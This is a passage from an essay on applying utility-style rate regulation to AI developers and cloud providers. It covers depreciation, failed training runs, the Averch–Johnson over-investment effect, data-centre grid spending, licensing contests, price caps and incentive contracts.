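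The companies also disagree with each other about how long their equipment will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five because of the pace of AI development, according to a company filing quoted in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate that year. Longer assumed lives added $2.6 billion to Meta's 2025 earnings of $60.5 billion, according to Mint's *Big Tech accounting creates a blind spot in the AI boom*.

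Experience with old chips doesn't settle how long a chip stays useful. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, an article on the technology website BGR, reports an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used chips last one to three years. It also cites a senior Google technologist who says some of the company's AI chips are still fully in use after seven or eight years. Rajgopal rightly points out that a chip can still work without earning enough to justify its cost. A commission would face this problem under the used-and-useful test, because a chip that still runs is used, but it isn't very useful if a new one could do the same work for less than the old one's electricity bill.

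A company might also favor long equipment lives when reporting to shareholders, because they make its profits look better, but argue for short lives before a rate commission, to recover its money before a competitor's chips arrive. The commission could require the same figure for both purposes, which would discourage exaggeration, though the figure would still be a guess. It could also speed up depreciation once equipment was plainly becoming obsolete, as telephone regulators did when computer-controlled switches replaced mechanical ones.

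### Who pays for a failed training run

Electricity regulators have had to decide who pays for power plants that never produced power. In 1967 Duquesne Light and other companies set out to build seven nuclear units. They cancelled four in 1980, after the Arab oil embargo and the accident at Three Mile Island had changed the outlook for electricity demand and nuclear power. Duquesne had spent about $35 million on the four. Pennsylvania's commission found that the companies had acted prudently at every stage, and let Duquesne recover the money over ten years. But a new state law barred charges for any plant that was not yet "used and useful". The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) that the state could make investors bear the loss.

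Suppose the invented AI provider spends $2.2 billion training a model that turns out to be no better than its old one. If customers repay the cost over five years with a 9 percent return, they pay an extra 14.5 cents per million tokens in the first year. If they repay the cost without a return, as Duquesne's customers would have under the commission's order, they pay an extra 10 cents. If investors bear the whole loss, customers pay nothing extra at first. But investors who expect more such losses will want a higher return, and each additional percentage point of return on $20 billion of equipment adds about 4.5 cents to the price.

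If a commission refused to let companies recover the cost of failed training runs and also held successful runs to an ordinary return, investors would soon stop funding them. If one run in five fails completely and the others return 9 percent after a year, investors lose about 13 percent on average. For investors to average a 9 percent return, the successful runs would have to return 36 percent, which would be fair but would look outrageous in a rate case.

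An AI regulator would also have a weaker constitutional position than Pennsylvania had. Duquesne's cancelled plants were 1.9 percent of its rate base, and losing them reduced its yearly revenue by only 0.4 percent, but the AI provider's failed run would equal 11 percent of its equipment investment. The Court also warned that a state could raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses from bad investments without gaining from good ones.

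Letting companies recover every prudent cost avoids these problems, but a commission would find it hard to judge which costs are prudent. It can compare a power plant with dozens of similar ones, but only a handful of companies know what a reasonable frontier training run looks like. If the commission approved nearly every run as prudent, a company would have little financial reason to stop one that was going badly.

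Developers and regulators could also fight over whether the rate base should include the cost of training done before regulation began. In the Hope case, the gas company wanted its rate base to include about $17 million of old drilling and other costs, most of which it had already charged as operating expenses. The commission refused, reasoning that customers had already paid those costs. An AI commission could apply the same reasoning to research that a developer had already written off. A developer that had been selling below cost could fairly reply that its investors had paid for the research, not its customers.

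### Proposals that mostly leave prices alone

Most people who want to treat AI companies like utilities are less interested in setting prices than in whom the companies must serve and what else they may own. The most detailed proposal comes from Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing (processing power and storage that companies rent out), models, and the applications people use. They worry that a few companies control the lower layers and can favour their own products in the layers above. Rate-setting gets only a brief mention. For a cloud company, the main possibilities would be:

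| Rule | What the company would have to do | What the regulator would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Give up its AI models and applications | Who owns what |
| Non-discrimination | Offer other AI developers the same terms as its own | Contracts, discounts and quality of service |
| Open access | Accept nearly any customer | Refusals and waiting times |
| Interoperability | Make it easy to move work to another provider | Technical standards |
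| Rate-setting | Charge what the commission decides | Costs, investments and the fair return |

Narechania and Sitaraman favour separation partly because it is easy to enforce. A 1906 American law barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, and anyone could see whether a railway owned a coal mine. Favouritism is much harder to detect, since it may consist of slightly slower service or a discount in a private contract. But separation also prevents a company from designing its whole system together, so Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators might leave chips and cloud computing under one owner. They suggest requiring chip companies to serve customers equally, at least while supply is short, and model companies to give application developers access on equal terms.

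A rule requiring equal treatment may soon lead to price control. A cloud company could charge every AI developer, including its own division, the same very high price. An independent developer would go out of business, while the cloud company would only be moving money between its own accounts. To stop this, the regulator would have to decide what price is reasonable, and would soon need much of the information that a rate case collects.

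In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) propose putting cloud computing under the state commissions that already regulate electricity. They argue that computing power is easy to meter and that a utility ought to offer everyone the same service. They object to secret discounts and to partnerships such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic. The commissions would enforce transparent prices, non-discrimination and interoperability, but the plan doesn't call for rate cases.

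State regulation fits cloud computing poorly because a data centre in Virginia can serve a customer in Oregon, who may not know where the work takes place. Electricity commissions already argue over how to divide the costs of a power plant that serves several states, even though they know which homes the wires reach. If cloud computing needed a regulator, a single federal one would make more sense.

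Price regulation of AI services is not on the agenda in Congress. The three main proposals of December 2026, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, concern safety rather than prices.

### Testing the natural-monopoly premise

Rate-setting makes the most sense for a natural monopoly. McNish, in *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem* (2025), thinks the usual definition is too broad for modern industries. Almost all software costs a lot to write and very little to copy, so nearly every program would qualify. McNish would regulate a product as a natural monopoly only if it also differs little from rival products, can be separated from the company's competitive businesses, has looked like a monopoly for long enough, and serves an important social purpose. The test applies to a particular asset or service, so Google as a whole could not be a natural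 monopoly, but its web index might be.

AI models have the economies of scale and arguably the social purpose, but they fit the other criteria poorly. They differ in ability, speed and price, and customers care about the differences. No developer has held the lead long enough to look like a permanent monopolist, and imitation is cheap, as Goldstein and Salib point out. Open-weight models also limit prices, and some American products already rely on Chinese ones.

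Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models will solve the problem. These models still need chips and usually a cloud provider, and free software has often failed to displace the leaders in other markets. The Firefox browser, for example, trails Chrome, Safari and Edge. Their argument is a good reason to look closely at cloud providers, but a weak reason to control the price of models. If anyone can download a nearly equivalent model and run it on rented chips, the cost of renting those chips largely determines the most a developer can charge.

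The steep fall in AI prices since 2023 does not by itself show that competition is keeping prices close to cost. Costs fell too, and even a monopolist will usually cut its price when its costs drop by 90 percent. A regulator would need to know how far the price exceeds the full cost of service, including training, and outsiders can rarely see that.

Cloud computing is much closer to a traditional utility. Basic computing power differs little from one company to the next, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled nearly two thirds of the world market in September 2025, according to Nie and colleagues. For now, the market looks more like an oligopoly, which has a few large sellers, than a natural monopoly, which one company could supply more cheaply than several. Mint reports a projection that five technology companies will spend $3 trillion on property and equipment over four years,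 which would be very wasteful if a single company could do the job much more cheaply. The spending doesn't rule out a natural monopoly later, because only one or two of these companies may survive the competition.

The cloud companies' power over customers also seems to come partly from the difficulty of switching providers. A developer that has built its product around one provider's special tools may have to rewrite much of it to move. Interoperability rules address that problem directly, while a rate commission would lower prices without making it easier to switch. The case for price controls is stronger where customers have no alternative, and advanced chips may sometimes come close to that. But a chip shortage is a poor reason for a price ceiling, since a ceiling neither produces more chips nor settles who should get them.

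### When cheaper is not better for customers

Even where suppliers have market power, pushing prices down can make the product worse. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models one AI developer that sells to two competing companies. Each company pays the developer to train the model further on specialised data, then sells the result to consumers. Thomson Reuters and the startup Harvey have built legal assistants on OpenAI's models in this way. Better training improves the product, but a company will pay for the training only if it can earn the money back.

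In the model, making the two companies compete harder on price helps consumers only when computing or preparing the data is expensive. Subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low. Stronger competition on quality, for example through rules against false claims about what a product can do, always helps. Price competition can hurt consumers because lower profit margins give the companies less reason to improve the product, and the loss in quality may outweigh the savings from lower prices.

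Stronger price competition can even raise the profits of the two competing companies that buy from the developer, and in some cases the developer, both companies and consumers all gain. Stronger quality competition is the only policy that reliably helps consumers, but the two companies would probably oppose it because it reduces their profits while raising the developer's.

As computing gets cheaper, encouraging price competition can stop working and a subsidy can become effective, so a regulator might need to change a policy that was right a few years earlier. Qian and colleagues don't model a commission that sets prices, and the effects of a price ceiling could depend on where it applies. A ceiling on the developer's fees could encourage the two companies to buy more training by making it cheaper, while a low ceiling on what consumers pay could discourage them. A commission that set only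 the price per token would also have to monitor the quality of the answers, because a provider could meet the ceiling by quietly switching its customers to a smaller and cheaper model.

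## Why regulated firms over-invest

A company under cost-of-service regulation earns a return on its equipment but only recovers what it spends on salaries and fuel. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of capital (the yearly percentage investors require), the owners gain whenever the company buys more equipment. For example, if the commission allows 10 percent and investors require 7 percent, a company that spends $1 billion on equipment nobody needs can charge customers a $100 million return in the first year, on top of depreciation. Investors require only $70 million of that, so the owners gain $30 million.

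*Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) generalizes this incentive and applies it to the American telephone and telegraph industry. Economists call the tendency to use too much capital the Averch–Johnson effect.

### The 1962 model

A monopolist uses K dollars of capital and L units of labour, which stands for all operating inputs. Its revenue R(K, L) depends on both. Each unit of labour costs w a year, and each dollar of capital costs r. The firm maximises its profit,

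R(K, L) − wL − rK,

but the regulator sets a limit on what is left for investors after operating costs:

R(K, L) − wL ≤ sK,

where s is the allowed return, which is higher than r. Taxes and depreciation are left out for simplicity. The usual way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier λ to the limit and maximise

R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK).

The multiplier is the amount by which profit would rise if the regulator let the firm keep one more dollar. It lies between 0 and 1 when the limit binds, meaning that the firm would earn more without it. Setting the derivatives for labour and capital to zero gives

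(1 − λ)(R_L − w) = 0, so R_L = w

(1 − λ)R_K = r − λs, so R_K = r − λ(s − r)/(1 − λ).

R_L is the extra revenue from one more unit of labour, and R_K is the extra revenue from one more dollar of capital. The firm hires labour until R_L equals the wage, w, as any firm would. But R_K is less than r, the cost of a dollar of capital. The firm still buys that capital because a larger K raises the limit on its earnings. A firm that minimised its costs would choose inputs so that R_K/R_L equalled r/w. Here the ratio is lower, so the firm uses too much capital and too little labour for the amount it produces.

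Suppose output is proportional to √(KL), and the price customers will pay is inversely proportional to the cube root of output. If capital costs 7 percent, an unregulated monopolist would earn a 14 percent return on it. The table shows what happens when a regulator allows 10 or 8 percent.

| | Unregulated | 10% allowed | 8% allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $30.6 billion |
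| Operating cost a year | $0.70 billion | $0.98 billion | $1.23 billion |
| Profit above the cost of capital | $700 million | $588 million | $306 million |
| Capital in the cheapest mix for the same output | $10.0 billion | $16.6 billion | $23.2 billion |
| Avoidable cost a year | none | $33 million | $128 million |
| Price (unregulated = 100) | 100 | 85 | 76 |

At an allowed return of 10 percent, the firm has $3 billion more capital than the cheapest mix would need, and the last dollar of that capital brings in 5 cents a year but costs 7. The avoidable cost is only about 1.4 percent of total cost, because the extra equipment saves almost as much in operating costs as it adds in capital costs. Customers pay 15 percent less than they would to an unregulated monopolist, so regulation is well worth having in this example despite the bias toward capital. With other technologies, regulation may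 not be worth having, because the regulated firm can produce less than an unregulated one.

A stricter limit on the rate of return makes the bias toward over-investment worse. Many people expect a smaller margin between the allowed return, s, and the cost of capital, r, to weaken the incentive to over-invest. *The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of lecture notes, treats this as a misunderstanding, because the limit itself distorts the firm's choices and the distortion is most severe as s approaches r. If s equals r, the owners earn only their cost of capital whatever the firm does, so they have no reason to over-invest or to economise.

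Averch and Johnson also predicted that a regulated firm would expand into other markets, even at a loss, if the regulator counted the new equipment in the rate base. Netz (1998), a survey of price regulation, describes how the firm weighs the loss against the extra return. If the extra return were 3 percentage points, $5 billion of equipment in the second market would bring in an additional $150 million a year, which the firm could spend on undercutting more efficient competitors. An AI company whose model prices are regulated might use a robot factory this way.

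The Averch–Johnson effect differs from plain waste. The firm in the table has no use for idle machines, since productive ones bring in revenue that supports more capital. Its mistake, from society's point of view, is to build an expensive plant that saves fuel when a cheaper plant would do. Plain waste, such as careless spending on fuel or salaries, earns the owners no return and happens because customers reimburse it.

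The useless $1 billion in the first example is a special case of over-investment called gold plating. It is profitable when customers keep buying at higher prices, as most electricity customers do, and when selling more would lower the price enough to reduce revenue. An auditor has a fair chance of finding an idle machine, but would find it much harder to prove that a useful one was slightly too expensive for the fuel it saved.

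### When the incentive weakens or reverses

The bias toward capital arises only if the ceiling on returns binds. A ceiling of 15 percent would not affect the monopolist in the table, which earns 14 percent without one and would still have reason to minimise its costs. The firm must also be able to replace labour or fuel with capital, and the commission must accept the spending when it reviews whether investments were prudent. Long gaps between rate cases weaken the bias because a company can then profit from cutting its costs. Competition may also reduce it. Netz cites a 1995 study that found American telephone companies used capital more efficiently once they faced rivals.

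If a company fears that the regulator will later refuse to let it recover an investment, it may build too little. Suppose a $1 billion power plant depreciates evenly over 40 years, again with an allowed return of 10 percent and a 7 percent cost of capital. The extra return over the plant's life is worth $286 million today. If the chance that the commission will refuse recovery of the plant's entire cost as soon as it is finished is more than about 22 percent, the company is better off not building it.

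In the 1980s American regulators refused to let utilities recover about $19 billion they had spent on nuclear plants, and the companies cancelled many of their plans for more. Such refusals could be opportunistic, because a regulator can lower prices after a plant is built without losing the plant. In *Regulatory Opportunism and Investment Behavior*, Lyon and Mayo (2005) examined how the penalised companies and others under the same regulators invested afterwards. They found little evidence of opportunism and concluded that regulators had mostly wanted to punish particular utilities for bad management.

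The fear that regulators will later cut returns may reduce investment even when regulators behave well. *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, published by Microeconomic Insights, summarises work by Claire Lim and Ali Yurukoglu, who fitted a model to data on American electricity distribution from 1990 to 2011. Regulators in the model want low prices and cannot commit to future returns. If they could, the value of utilities' capital would be about 60 percent higher and power cuts 18 percent lower. The exact figures depend on the model, but in the data, commissions with more Republican members allow higher returns, and utilities that expect higher returns invest more and have fewer power cuts. Those utilities also lose more electricity in their lines, apparently because the commissions monitor them less closely.

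The same company can both over-invest and under-invest. Averch and Johnson ask whether a firm uses the cheapest mix of inputs for what it produces, while Lim and Yurukoglu ask whether more reliable service would be worth its cost. A utility might choose overpriced substations that the commission always approves, yet refuse to bury its power lines because it doubts a future commission would pay for the work.

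### Fifty years of tests

Economists began testing the model on American power stations in the 1970s. A more expensive station can get more electricity out of the same fuel, so a company biased towards capital should build stations that are more efficient than the price of fuel justifies. Courville and Spann both reported a bias in 1974, but Boyes found none in 1976. Petersen's *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) used three measures of how strictly states regulated, and found that where allowed returns were lower, costs were higher and capital made up a larger share of them, as the model predicts.

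McKay (1978), in *Two Essays on the Economics of Electricity Supply*, rebuilt the data behind the three positive studies and found serious faults in all of them. Courville had measured capital by the total cost of new plants built between 1948 and 1966. Large plants cost more and are more efficient, but a company chooses their size mainly to meet demand. When McKay measured capital by cost per unit of capacity for the 1960–66 plants, it explained less than half a percent of the variation in efficiency. Spann had shown, at most, that the limit on returns was binding. Utilities also paid higher property taxes than other industries, which discouraged them from using capital and could have offset the bias toward it.

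Petersen's result had a simpler explanation. Most of the plants without statewide regulation were in Texas, and all seven Texas plants burned only natural gas, compared with four of the 46 plants in regulated states. Gas plants are cheaper to build and run than those that can burn coal, so the difference in costs may have had nothing to do with regulation.

McKay's test compared the cost of making a plant more efficient with the fuel this would save, and found no bias. It could not detect a company that built too many plants or retired old ones too early, so it doesn't disprove the effect. Later surveys differ on how much the research established. Netz counted somewhat more evidence for the effect than against it, including a study in which seven of nine Japanese utilities significantly over-invested. *Assessing the Averch-Johnson-Wellisz Effect for Regulated Utilities* (2014) examined 192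 articles and found that 39 percent had not specified or tested the conditions the effect requires, and that nearly all the rest had other problems.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), in *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited*, have much better data, from more than 3,500 American electricity and gas rate cases between 1980 and 2022. They first estimated what shareholders really require, using a standard formula:

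required return = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium.

Here β measures how strongly a company's shares move with the stock market, and the premium is the extra return investors demand for holding shares in general. With government bonds at 4 percent, a β of 0.6 and a premium of 5 percentage points, shareholders require a return of 7 percent. With a β of 0.9 and a premium of 6 points, they require 9.4 percent, so experts in a rate case have a lot of room to disagree. In the study's central estimate, regulators allowed returns 2 to 5 points higher than shareholders required over most of the past three decades. With assumptions closer to the utilities' own, the excess was still 0.5 to 2 points.

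Part of the explanation is timing. Allowed returns rose quickly when interest rates rose and fell slowly when interest rates fell, because utilities ask for a new rate case when it benefits them. Each extra year between cases was associated with an excess return about 0.14 percentage points higher. Regulators also tended to round the return to a whole number, which can cost customers millions of dollars.

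Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimated the effect on investment by comparing each utility with itself from one rate case to the next, after removing changes that affected all utilities at once. An extra percentage point of return to shareholders was associated with 3 to 4 percent more capital and no clear change in operating costs. Causation could run the other way, since a state that wants a bigger grid might raise the return to get it. Some of the extra capital may also be equipment that utilities took over from other companies, which would raise their rate base without adding to the country's total capital.

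The study describes this as potential new evidence for the Averch–Johnson effect, but the result doesn't fit the 1962 model very well. In the table above, a higher allowed return leads to less capital, which is the pattern Petersen was looking for. The new result fits the simpler example of the $1 billion purchase, in which the commission approves most of what a company proposes, customers keep buying, and a bigger margin makes each proposal more attractive to the company. That is probably closer to how utilities behave today.

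Excess returns cost customers about $7 billion a year in 2019 dollars, with a range of $3–11 billion. About $6 billion of that is the excess return on capital that utilities would have owned anyway, and about $1 billion comes from the additional capital. The table also shows a large gain for the owners and a small loss from the wrong mix of inputs. A commission that wants to save customers money should therefore focus more on excess returns than on excess investment.

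### Utilities building for data centres

The growth of AI is now testing this incentive on a large scale. PowerLines (2026), a consumer group, reviewed 51 investor-owned utilities and found that they plan to spend at least $1.4 trillion through 2030, up from $1.1 trillion in the previous year's five-year plans. Thirty-two cited data centres and growing demand as a reason. Duke, which has the largest plan, expects its rate base to grow faster partly because of data centres, and its executives don't expect any of the projects to fall through (T&D World, *Duke Raises Rate Base Growth Forecast For Next Five Years*). Good (2026) reports that investors, who used to buy utility shares for safety, now treat them as a growth investment with more risk.

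Most of this spending may be necessary, since old equipment needs replacing and 28 of the utilities mentioned storms and other extreme weather. But a utility has little reason to look for cheaper alternatives. Better software or a deal with customers to use less power at busy times can sometimes replace a new line, but PowerLines points out that a utility usually earns no return on these operating expenses. Over the past five years, commissions have also approved 64 percent of the money utilities asked for, up from 52 percent over the previous 20.

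Whether other customers gain or lose depends largely on whether the data centres open. Suppose a utility has fixed grid costs of $2 billion a year and sells 20 billion kilowatt-hours, so its fixed cost is 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. It then spends another $500 million a year on the grid for data centres expected to use 10 billion kilowatt-hours. If they open and pay the average rate, the fixed cost falls to 8.3 cents for everyone. If they never open and the commission approves the spending anyway, the fixed cost rises to 12.5 cents and the utility still earns its return.

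Demand forecasts therefore matter a great deal, and the utility makes them. AEP, which serves 11 states, recently doubled its forecast of new demand by 2030 to 56 gigawatts, though its system currently peaks at 35 gigawatts (Martin and Peskoe, 2025). *Extracting Profits from the Public*, the source of these figures, gives two reasons to doubt such forecasts. Big forecasts attract investors, and a technology company that wants quick service may ask several utilities to supply the same data centre, so that each one counts it.

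Martin and Peskoe reviewed nearly 50 regulatory proceedings and doubt that utilities keep data-centre costs off other customers' bills. Many of the contracts are confidential. Dividing the cost of a shared power line is also a matter of judgement, and a commission that insists on strict terms may lose the project to another state. PowerLines estimates that households could pay nearly half of the planned $1.4 trillion if the costs are divided as they are now.

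Some evidence, however, fits the idea that more customers can make the grid cheaper for each. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) notes that some of the largest price increases were in states such as California and New York, where demand fell, though those states differ from the rest of the country in many other ways. Regulators have also begun to respond with special tariffs that aim to charge very large customers for the costs they cause. E3 counts at least 38 of these since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. A tariff that made a data centre pay for most of its promised demand, whether or not it used the power, would move the risk to the company best able to judge its own plans, and would probably make forecasts more cautious.

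### What AI developers would buy

If a commission regulated the rates of an AI developer, chips, buildings and power plants would enter the rate base, but rented computing would not. The developer would have a reason to own data centres instead of renting them, and to buy more chips instead of hiring people to make its software more efficient.

Suppose a regulated firm can serve the same extra customers either with $1 billion of chips that last five years or with a team of engineers that costs $200 million a year. Leaving out electricity, the chips cost an average of $242 million a year ($200 million in depreciation and $42 million in capital costs), so the engineers are cheaper. But if the regulator allows a 10 percent return on capital, the chips earn the firm's owners an average of $18 million a year above the cost of capital, while the engineers earn them nothing. Customers would pay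 an average of $260 million a year for the chips.

A commission could treat a training run as either an asset or an operating cost. If it treated the finished model as an asset, the developer would earn a return on everything it spent on training, and would lean towards larger runs. If it treated training as an operating cost, the developer would earn no return, and customers would pay the whole bill in one year. Safety researchers' salaries would normally be an operating cost, so a developer that could meet a safety requirement with either more researchers or more chips would prefer the chips, because it would earn a return on them.

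Fast obsolescence weakens the incentive for any single purchase. The extra return on $1 billion of five-year chips is worth about $77 million today, compared with $286 million for the 40-year power plant, and a 7 percent chance that the commission will refuse recovery is enough to cancel the extra return on the chips. The difference is smaller for a company as a whole, because its extra return each year depends on the size of its rate base. A developer that keeps replacing its chips and holds its rate base at $20 billion still earns an extra $600 million a year, but it has to go back to the commission more often, which gives the commission more chances to refuse.

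Competition is a bigger obstacle to over-investment, since a developer with rivals can't raise its prices to pay for unneeded equipment the way a utility can. A 10 percent cap on returns also doesn't constrain a developer that is losing money. The bias would become serious only if the developer had a secure monopoly, or if the commission kept competitors out.

AI companies could over-build even without rate regulation, however. Mint projects that five technology companies will spend $3 trillion over four years, or $750 billion a year, which is more than two and a half times the yearly average in the utilities' plans. Some of that spending could be wasteful because a company can profit by taking business from its rivals. A $10 billion data centre that brings its owner $12 billion of business is profitable even if $5 billion of that business would otherwise have gone to a rival, whose own data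 centre then stands partly empty. Fear of falling behind may increase spending further.

In an unregulated race, shareholders and lenders lose money if demand disappoints, so they have a reason to stop the spending. Guaranteed cost recovery would remove that reason, but a cap on returns would also remove the enormous profits that make companies race. Rate regulation might therefore reduce total investment but increase the share spent on chips, if the commission were willing to reject bad projects.

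The estimate for utilities gives a very rough idea of the size of the bias. If AI companies responded as electric utilities do, which is doubtful, an excess return of 3 percentage points for shareholders would lead to about 10 percent more capital, or $300 billion on top of $3 trillion. Even if that figure is right, a race could easily produce more excess capital.

### Spending to win a licence

A licence has no rate base, but it can still cause over-investment if the government issues only a few. Companies will then spend money to be among the winners. In a standard model of such contests, n identical firms compete for one licence worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each one spends

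V(n − 1)/n²,

which adds up to V(n − 1)/n. If five developers compete for a licence worth $10 billion, each spends $1.6 billion and together they spend $8 billion, most of what the licence is worth. This isn't all waste if the money goes into better security. But four of the five firms may have built secure data centres that they have no permission to use.

An auction avoids this, because only the winner pays and the government gets the money. The Federal Communications Commission first awarded mobile-telephone licences through hearings, then by lottery, and has auctioned them since 1994. For frontier AI, though, the company willing to pay most for a licence may be the one that plans to spend least on safety. The simplest solution is to license every developer that meets the standard, without limiting the number. The release approvals in the MONITOR Act would work roughly this way. Pramila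 Jayapal's charter framework is more likely to cause a contest, because Congress would choose among the largest companies.

A deadline can cause a similar rush. If a law exempted models trained before it took effect, a developer might bring forward a $2 billion training run, and buy the chips for it at a bad time, to finish before the deadline. Most of the SAFE draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law, which is long enough to complete such a run. Applying the rules to all models still in use after the start date would remove most of the advantage of finishing early.

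### Spending to satisfy the regulator

Even when every qualified firm can get a licence, a developer may spend its safety budget on what the regulator can see, such as a long test report or a large compliance department. It is harder to show an inspector that senior engineers took an odd result seriously and spent a month tracing it.

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars on precautions the regulator can see and y million on precautions it can't see, and that together they provide √x + √y units of protection. The square roots mean that each kind of precaution adds less protection the more the firm already has of it. A developer with $100 million gets the most protection, 14.1 units, by splitting the money equally. If it spends everything on visible precautions, it gets 10 units, 29 percent less, but the regulator sees twice as much safety work and may well conclude that the firm has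 improved.

Firms can spend too much on safety overall, as well as dividing the money badly. A developer that would lose billions if refused a licence has good reason to pay for a tenth round of tests that will probably find nothing, if there is a small chance that the regulator will ask for it. McKay describes something comparable in electricity, where utilities kept spare capacity to meet an informal reliability standard that no one had derived from the cost of a power cut. Some excess is easier to accept for AI, because developers acting alone would spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders. The regulator would still reduce the waste by announcing the pass mark in advance and by giving developers credit for dangerous flaws they find and report themselves.

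Combining licensing with rate regulation would strengthen the distortion. If a safety standard required a secure data centre, the rate commission could hardly call the building imprudent, so it would add the cost to the rate base. At the returns used above, $1 billion of secure buildings would earn the owners an extra $30 million in the first year. The developer would therefore stop resisting such precautions and might ask for a stricter standard. It would not have this reason to welcome a rule requiring more safety researchers.

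## Price caps and incentive contracts

Under cost-of-service regulation, a company that cuts its costs keeps the savings only until the next rate case, when the commission lowers its prices to match. Economists call the time between reviews regulatory lag. If a utility can permanently save $100 million a year and discounts future money at 7 percent, the saving is worth about $1.43 billion today. If the next review is five years away, the company keeps $410 million of that, or 29 percent. If the review is one year away, it keeps only $93 million, so it would do much better to wait and make the cut just after the review.

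Joskow (1974), in *Inflation and environmental concern*, argued that American commissions cared more about the price on the bill than about the return on capital. They left companies alone while prices weren't rising, so nobody enforced the limit on returns and the Averch–Johnson effect weakened. Joskow's evidence, according to *A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, was that utilities asked for more hearings when their average costs rose. In the 1970s fuel prices and interest rates climbed quickly, and regulatory lag began to hurt the companies, which had to wait for permission to charge more. Joskow (1989) described the system, which had long worked smoothly, as close to collapse.

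### Inflation minus X

A price cap makes the lag deliberate, because the regulator fixes a formula for several years. The British formula is

new price ≤ old price × (1 + RPI − X),

where RPI is the yearly increase in the Retail Price Index, a measure of inflation, and X is a percentage chosen in advance. With 5 percent inflation and an X of 3 percent, prices may rise by 2 percent. The limit applies to the average of a basket of prices, so the company can usually raise one price if it lowers another.

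In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls proposing the formula in early 1983, when the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT). Officials had wanted to set a maximum and a minimum return. Littlechild preferred to limit the prices of services that did not yet face competition, and expected competition to replace the cap. Choosing X was supposed to be quick, but the government and BT took about 15 months to agree. The Treasury wanted at least 3 and perhaps as much as 7.5, while BT wanted no more than 1. They settled on 3 after extending the cap to long-distance calls.

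When a cap expires, the regulator needs a new X, and British regulators were soon calculating returns on capital again. For the company that ran the high-voltage electricity grid, Littlechild's office forecast efficient operating costs, depreciation and a return on capital for the next four years. It then chose X so that the company's revenue would equal those costs in present value. This requires much of the same information as a rate case, but the result stays in force for years even if the company beats the forecast.

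Suppose a company charges 100 and has cut its costs, including a fair return, to 80. The regulator could lower the price to 80 immediately. It could also let the price glide down over five years, in which case (leaving out inflation)

(1 − X)⁵ = 0.8, so X ≈ 4.4 percent.

On the gradual path, the company collects extra profits totaling 38 percent of one year's original revenue. The water regulator used a glide path in 1994, when it planned to lower most companies' real returns from around 13 percent to 6 or 7 percent over ten years.

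Customers may find such a gradual reduction hard to accept. After the government sold the electricity distribution companies in 1990, their profits rose far above forecasts, and members of Parliament demanded an early review. Littlechild refused, because breaking a five-year promise would make investors demand higher returns and undermine the method. In August 1994 he proposed immediate cuts of 11 to 17 percent, with an X of 2 afterwards. The press considered this too generous to the companies. In March 1995, weeks before the new prices took effect, he reopened the review, and later added cuts of 10 to 13 percent and raised X to 3.

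### Letting the firm choose its contract

A firm under a price cap keeps all of its savings until the next review, while a firm whose costs the regulator fully reimburses keeps none. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole studied the contracts in between in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986). In simple form, the regulator reimburses the firm's measured cost and adds

payment = a − b × cost,

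where a is a fixed sum and b, between 0 and 1, is the share of any saving that the firm keeps. If b is 0, the firm has complete insurance against bad luck, such as a jump in chip prices, but no reason to economise. If b is 1, the firm receives a fixed total of a and bears all of any overrun, so it has every reason to economise.

Suppose a low-cost developer would spend $1,000 million on a training run if it made no effort to economize, and a high-cost developer would spend $1,100 million. Either can cut its spending by $e million, but the effort costs its managers the equivalent of $(e²/400) million. The regulator sees only the final spending and thinks the two types are equally likely. A developer that keeps a fraction b of each dollar it saves stops cutting at e = 200b. It saves $200 million when b = 1, at an effort cost of $100 million, and $100 million when b = 0.5, at an effort cost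 of $25 million.

| Arrangement | Paid to the low-cost developer | Paid to the high-cost developer | Average payment | Rent of the low-cost developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement (b = 0) | $1,000 million | $1,100 million | $1,050 million | none |
| One fixed price (b = 1) | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | $100 million |
| Choice of two contracts | $950 million | $1,025 million | $987.5 million | $50 million |

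In the last row, the regulator offers a choice between a fixed price of $950 million and a contract with b = 0.5 and a = $525 million. The high-cost developer would lose $50 million on the fixed price, so it takes the weaker contract and breaks even. The low-cost developer can earn $50 million from the fixed price.

The regulator can't take away that $50 million, because the low-cost developer could always choose the weaker contract. Under that contract, its costs would be $100 million lower than the high-cost developer's, and it would keep half the difference. Lowering b in the weaker contract would reduce the rent but also make the high-cost developer less careful. With these numbers, setting b at 0.5 is the best compromise.

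In 1995, the Federal Communications Commission offered regional telephone companies a menu of three price-cap plans, according to *Price Regulation and Incentives* (Sappington, 2000). A company that cut its inflation-adjusted charges to long-distance carriers by 4.0 percent a year could keep all its earnings up to a return of 12.25 percent, half of the next two points, and nothing above that. A company that cut them by 4.7 percent had sharing up to a return of 20.25 percent, and one that cut them by 5.3 percent could keep all its earnings. Only a company confident of lowering its costs would choose the largest cut.

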